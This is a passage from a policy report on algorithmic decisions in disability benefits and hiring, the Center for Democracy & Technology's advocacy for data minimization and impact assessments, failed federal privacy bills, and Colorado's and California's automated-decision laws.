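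The best argument for these algorithms is consistency, which Kim and Eisler also count as a strength of hiring algorithms. Under Arkansas's old system, two nurses could give different hours of care to people with the same needs. But a formula is fair only if its scores and weights reflect what people need. In Oregon, the plaintiffs argued that the new formula had cut hours for people whose needs had stayed the same or grown.

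*Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens*, a study of US unemployment insurance, found that automation improves accuracy in simpler programs but can increase errors in complex ones. Home care is probably closer to the complex programs, since each person's budget depends on their body, home and family. Automation may therefore be easier to justify for checking an applicant's income than for deciding how many hours of care someone needs.

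Michigan's experience weakens the fraud argument. In 2013 the state's automated system made roughly 48,000 fraud accusations against people receiving unemployment insurance, five times as many as the previous system. A state review later found that 93 percent of the fraud findings were wrong, and the resulting lawsuits cost the state $75 million. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban add that fraud by recipients is rare and accounts for little of the money that agencies pay out improperly. This evidence doesn't rule out using software to flag suspicious claims if a person investigates before the state stops any payment.

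States may also want to spend less. In Indiana, officials presented automated welfare decisions as a way to fight fraud and waste, while the governor openly wanted far fewer people on welfare. Upturn's *Public Benefits* page, which summarizes a study of home-care algorithms, calls the algorithms "political and budgetary tools" for controlling access to care. A state can lawfully choose to spend less on some services, but an algorithm can make that choice look like a technical measurement of need. The duty to consult the public helps because the state must then defend the choice openly.

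### What the report recommended, and a larger set of cases

Brown and colleagues urge states to treat adopting an algorithm as a policy decision, not an ordinary purchase. States should consult the public, use representative data, test whether a tool meets individual needs, and keep auditing and updating it. Before a cut takes effect, the person should receive an explanation of the factors behind it, a chance to appeal, and help with the appeal if their disability makes it necessary. Brown and colleagues also accept that some uses may be too dangerous for any regulation to make safe.

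An appendix lists tools that states were using, or that the authors suspected involved algorithms, in September 2020. Its examples come from 44 states and the District of Columbia, but they include simple data matching as well as home-care formulas, so not all of them are comparable to Idaho's system. Human review varied greatly. Wisconsin had staff investigate unexpected results until they considered them accurate. In one Maryland program, people could ask for a review, but the state would check only whether the assessor had followed the standard procedure and would not reconsider the score, so a review might not correct a mistake.

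The 2020 report discusses only a few lawsuits in detail. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas (2025) examined 71 federal and state court dockets on disability, unemployment and food benefits, and found that systems departed from the law when flawed data, poor design choices or the inherent limits of software distorted the legal rules they were supposed to apply. Idaho's unrepresentative records are an example of flawed data, and Oregon's formula, which assessors could not override, of a poor design choice. Gules-Guctas concludes that these are failures of governance as well as technology, and that fixing problems after they appear is not enough.

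This supports the 2020 report's account of how benefits algorithms fail. But both works study systems that people took to court, and a tool that worked well would be less likely to end up there. We therefore can't use them to estimate how often these algorithms fail or what share of the tools in the appendix are unlawful.

*Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Gules-Guctas, 2023), an earlier dissertation based on interviews and court records, gives a reason to doubt audits, one of CDT's remedies. It found that lawsuits revealed types of error that formal, top-down audits miss. It also found that people struggled to identify errors before they sued, partly because agencies did not explain decisions and partly because hearings were a poor place to question an algorithm. Their chance of getting a remedy depended heavily on whether they could bring a due process claim. An audit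 could have caught Idaho's failure to update its formula, but it might have missed that one person's budget no longer covered the help that person needed.

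## What did Shetty and CDT ask lawmakers and regulators to require?

CDT has also asked Congress, federal agencies and states for rules that apply before a system harms anyone, because benefits lawsuits usually begin after a state has announced a cut, and rejected job applicants may never learn enough to sue. Its two main requests are data minimization and impact assessments. Data minimization would limit organizations to collecting and using the personal data they need for a stated purpose. In impact assessments, organizations would have to document the harms a system may cause and what they have done to reduce those harms.

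Most of this work is credited to CDT or to Shetty's colleagues. One exception is Shetty's short statement to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

### Shetty's statement to the FTC

In 2022 the FTC was considering a rule on commercial surveillance (the collection and use of people's data for profit). At a public forum that September, Shetty asked the agency to close enforcement gaps that affect marginalized people (Shetty, 2022, *Statement on behalf of the Center for Democracy & Technology*).

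She began with advertising. Companies aim ads for important opportunities at people who already tend to use them, because past use predicts who will respond. People who had less access in the past are less likely to see the ads, and they struggle to show that they would have applied if they had seen them.

She then discussed automated decisions, including hiring tools that stop disabled applicants from advancing. She said people need "real transparency" about how and why a system processes their data before they can bring a viable discrimination claim. She added that civil rights laws may not clearly cover companies that now do the work of an employer, landlord or lender. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* later faced this problem when they had to argue that a software vendor was the employers' agent. She also noted that the FTC's notice had not mentioned disabled or LGBTQ+ people.

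Two months later, *Comments on Commercial Surveillance ANPR* (Brown, Crawford and colleagues, 2022) urged the FTC to address excessive collection and secondary uses of sensitive data. Shetty is one of ten people named in the CDT filing. The FTC had still not proposed a rule when the administration changed in January 2025.

### What existing laws miss

CDT made its broadest case in March 2023, in 57 pages of comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. It argued that whether US privacy laws protect data mostly depends on who holds it, so the same information can lose its protection when it moves to another company.

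Health data is the clearest example. HIPAA, the main health privacy law, covers doctors, insurers and the companies that support them, but not most apps, fitness trackers or data brokers (companies that collect and sell data about people they have no direct relationship with). Flo, a period-tracking app, shared details of users' cycles and pregnancies with outside analytics companies after promising to limit such sharing. Crisis Text Line, a mental health hotline, gave a for-profit spinoff data from people seeking help, and stopped after press reports.

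Disabled people may expose more data because they rely more on health apps, benefits agencies and internet-connected devices. An app for obsessive-compulsive disorder shared user data with Google and Meta for advertising. Using the app suggests a diagnosis, even though the shared data was not itself medical. CDT also warned that insurers could use data from smart-home devices to raise premiums or end coverage for disabled people who depend on those devices. The company Verisk gathers such data for insurers, but CDT does not name anyone who lost coverage this way.

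Location data can reveal visits to a clinic, shelter or place of worship. The FTC sued the data broker Kochava in 2022 over sales of such data, but a lawsuit comes after the data has spread. Removing names gives limited protection because *New York Times* reporters found that someone's home and office locations were usually enough to identify them.

Two laws cover parts of the market for financial data. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act applies to financial institutions, but not clearly to the technology companies that now process payments. The Fair Credit Reporting Act limits the purposes for which companies may share consumer reports. Marketing isn't a permitted purpose, but companies that sell data for marketing argue that the act does not apply to them.

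### The remedy CDT proposed

CDT wants companies, rather than individuals, to be responsible for protecting personal data. Few people can read every privacy policy, and they cannot refuse consent to a data broker they have never heard of. Under CDT's proposal, companies could collect sensitive data only if it was strictly necessary for a service the person requested. They would have to delete it afterwards and could not reuse it for advertising, except perhaps where someone had specifically opted in.

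CDT would prohibit automated decision systems from using data about protected traits, or data that tends to disadvantage marginalized groups, if the data has no bearing on whether a person could meet obligations such as paying rent. It would also prohibit using such data if an effective and less discriminatory alternative exists. A landlord's blanket rule against applicants with arrest records would probably violate the first prohibition, since an arrest without a conviction is weak evidence of whether a tenant will pay.

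Companies would also have to assess whether a system is fit for its purpose and its potential disparate impact on every marginalized group subject to it. They would publish the results or a summary. CDT opposed relying on industry codes or self-certification because a company could technically comply with them while disclosing little.

### ADPPA and APRA

CDT told NTIA that many of these principles were already in the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), a bipartisan 2022 bill. Section 207 prohibited companies from handling personal data in a way that denied people equal enjoyment of goods or services because of race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability. It also required "large data holders" to assess every year any algorithm that posed a consequential risk of harm. Large data holders were companies with annual revenue of at least $250 million and data on more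 than 5 million people, or sensitive data on more than 200,000. The assessment had to describe the algorithm's purpose, data and outputs, and the steps the company was taking against harms such as disparate impact.

The main weakness was that companies would assess themselves, and a company has little reason to look hard for evidence that could support a lawsuit against it. Companies would have to send the assessment to the FTC but could choose whether to publish a summary. The FTC could have compared an assessment with later complaints, so this was better than having no record, but it fell short of the public results and outside scrutiny that CDT wanted.

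The bill also left out much of what the earlier lawsuits concerned. Amendments excluded government agencies, so Section 207 would not have bound Idaho when it set care budgets. The bill's definition of personal data excluded information employers collect about job applicants solely for hiring.

Even so, Lee (2022) of the Future of Privacy Forum, a group with corporate support, told Congress that ADPPA had more civil rights protection than any of the five state privacy laws enacted by then. A House committee approved ADPPA 53 to 2, according to a model bill from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the *State Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2023). But ADPPA never received a floor vote, according to testimony by Jain (2024), CDT's vice president of policy. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had objected that it did not guarantee the same protections as California's law, which it would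 largely have replaced.

The draft American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) of 2024 was another attempt at a federal privacy law. It would have overridden conflicting state privacy laws but kept state consumer protection and civil rights laws, according to CSIS's *Modernizing U.S. Commercial Privacy Standards for a Digital Economy*. CDT's *April Newsletter* praised the draft's data minimization rules, civil rights protections and limits on data brokers.

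In June, a new draft of the bill removed the ban on discrimination, the impact assessments, and the right to opt out of AI decisions about things like housing and credit. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law called a privacy law without such protections "a house with no foundation" and urged representatives to vote no. Removing the civil rights section lost the bill some supporters and didn't win over enough opponents, who included House Republican leaders. The House committee cancelled its vote on June 27, 2024, and the bill expired with that Congress.

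In April 2025, CDT (2025) again asked for data minimization in a submission to a House privacy working group. It cited a poll in which 72 percent of Republicans and 79 percent of Democrats supported limiting companies to the data they need to provide their service. It also argued that companies with less data would have fewer ways to break civil rights laws.

The Republican SECURE Data Act would instead replace 22 state privacy laws with a national standard, according to *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* reported that supporters at a June 2026 hearing described the bill as a sensible extension of the state laws, while opponents said it favored companies over consumers.

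### Federal agencies change course

CDT also wanted agencies to use their existing powers. In May 2023 it sent comments on tenant screening to the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) (CDT 2023), and in July it answered the CFPB's questions about data brokers (CDT 2023). The CFPB then proposed applying the Fair Credit Reporting Act's protections to sensitive information that brokers sell (CFPB 2024). That would have narrowed the gap CDT had described to NTIA, but the bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

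Federal policy on disparate impact has reversed. In April 2025, before the 2026 opinion on employment law, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability under any statute. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules implementing a ban on race discrimination by organizations that receive federal money.

Neither action changed the ADA. But impact assessments are less useful if the federal agencies that receive them will not act on disparate impact, so state rules now matter more.

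### Colorado and California

Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, came closest to what CDT had asked for. It required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, according to the New Mexico Legislature's *Colorado's SB24-205*. It also required impact assessments.

Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. The legislature delayed it to June 30, 2026, and it faced a federal lawsuit. A court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state's attorney general committed not to enforce it that summer. On May 14 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. A task force he had appointed negotiated it in private. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, blamed "massive amounts of money" for the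 first one's defeat, according to Kiowa County Press' *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026).

Colorado's new act drops the impact assessments and the framework built around algorithmic discrimination, and relies instead on disclosure, correction and human review (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026). Existing discrimination laws still apply.

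California issued its rules under its consumer privacy law. Early in the process, in May 2022, CDT's Eric Null and Andrew Crawford testified to the state's privacy agency about data minimization and sensitive data. The final rules on automated decisions take effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's act. The table is based on the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Zweifel-Keegan's comparison of the two regimes in *A view from DC* (2026).

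| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any size of organization, if the tool materially influences the decision | Larger businesses and data sellers, if the tool decides without meaningful human involvement |
| Notice | Before use; a prominent public notice is enough | Before use, with details of how the tool works |
| Explanation | Within 30 days of an adverse decision | On request |
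| Appeal | Human review on request, where commercially reasonable | An opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions |
| Assessment | None | A risk assessment by the business |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Privacy agency and attorney general |

Suppose an employer scores applicants with a personality test, and a trained recruiter considers the score along with other evidence and makes the final decision. California's rules do not apply because a human made the decision, but Colorado's do if the score affected the outcome. Colorado's approach is closer to Shetty's view that human sign-off is not enough.

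California also lets businesses skip both the opt-out and the appeal when a tool for hiring or admission decisions only assesses applicants' ability to perform. The tool must work for that purpose and must not unlawfully discriminate. A business would have to judge whether its own test meets these conditions, which is the self-assessment problem again. A rejected autistic applicant might get no appeal because the employer wrongly believes its test is fair.

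Colorado's act has its own gaps. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lets people correct inaccurate data but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". An applicant could correct a wrong employment date but not a low score for optimism, though they could ask for human review. The reviewer must have training, authority to change the decision and access to the main factors behind the score, and must not simply defer to the system. This definition of review is strong, but employers with thousands of applicants may be able to use the words "commercially reasonable" to avoid it.

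The act also exempts spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning. It might still cover a tool like Idaho's Excel formula, because program managers had little discretion to change the results, but a state could argue that the tool is exempt.

People cannot sue directly under Colorado's act. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix it before taking action. A correction 60 days later may be too late for someone who has lost a job or an apartment.

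### The case against state rules

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, argues that even Colorado's narrower act will be hard to follow. The state published interim draft rules in October 2026, less than three months before the act takes effect. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the Chamber that the draft goes beyond the statute and that the state has published no quantitative analysis of the cost. He asked for 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replied that this statement is not binding.

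The request for more time is reasonable, since a company can't design a notice before it knows what the notice must contain. The lack of a cost analysis is a weaker argument against the rules themselves, because without one nobody knows whether the costs outweigh the benefits. The harms to rejected applicants are also unmeasured.

Businesses also object to following different rules in each state. The table supports their objection, since an employer in both states would have to apply two definitions of a covered tool and prepare two notices. CDT has been willing to accept a national standard in exchange for strong federal protections. It supported ADPPA and APRA although both would have overridden state privacy laws, and in 2024 Null published an article titled *States Are Letting Us Down on Privacy*.

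A third objection is that disparate-impact liability encourages companies to adjust results by race or sex to avoid lawsuits. A December 2025 order by President Trump applied this objection to AI, claiming that Colorado's 2024 law might force models to produce false results. That could happen if a company changed accurate scores just to equalize pass rates. But disparate-impact law generally allows justified tests, and a company can often remove an irrelevant measure, such as eye contact for a job that doesn't need it, without falsifying anything.

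The same order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The FTC later proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override even Colorado's scaled-back act, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). A policy statement gives an agency's view of the law, but courts would make the final decision.

Congress could override state laws more directly. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026, House members of both parties proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The effect of such a law on disabled people would depend on whether it kept state civil rights laws, as APRA's first draft did.

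### Does data minimization prevent bias testing?

CDT's two main requests can conflict. An auditor checking a hiring test for disability bias needs to know who is disabled, but an employer doesn't need that information to run the test, so a strict rule against collecting unnecessary sensitive data could bar the employer from asking for it.

A law can make an exception for bias testing. ADPPA would have exempted companies' self-testing for unlawful discrimination from its ban on discriminatory data use, but companies would still have had to meet the bill's separate limits on sensitive data. The European Union's AI Act more explicitly allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to conditions on security and deletion.

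An exception works better for race than for disability. Auditors can estimate race from surnames and addresses, as the CFPB has done in lending cases. They have no comparable method for disability, and building one would mean inferring diagnoses from people's behavior, a practice CDT wants to restrict. Asking applicants directly would miss those who lack a diagnosis or fear disclosing one. Even an audit that publishes only totals could expose people if a workplace has just a few employees with a particular disability. CDT warned NTIA that outsiders can often re-identify people in aggregated data.

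Testing with volunteers is probably the better solution. An independent auditor could recruit people with different disabilities, have them take the test before employers use it, and keep their medical information from employers. Studies like *Screened Out* are expensive and usually too small to estimate pass rates for each disability, but they can reveal specific barriers that an employer can remove without asking any applicant for a diagnosis.
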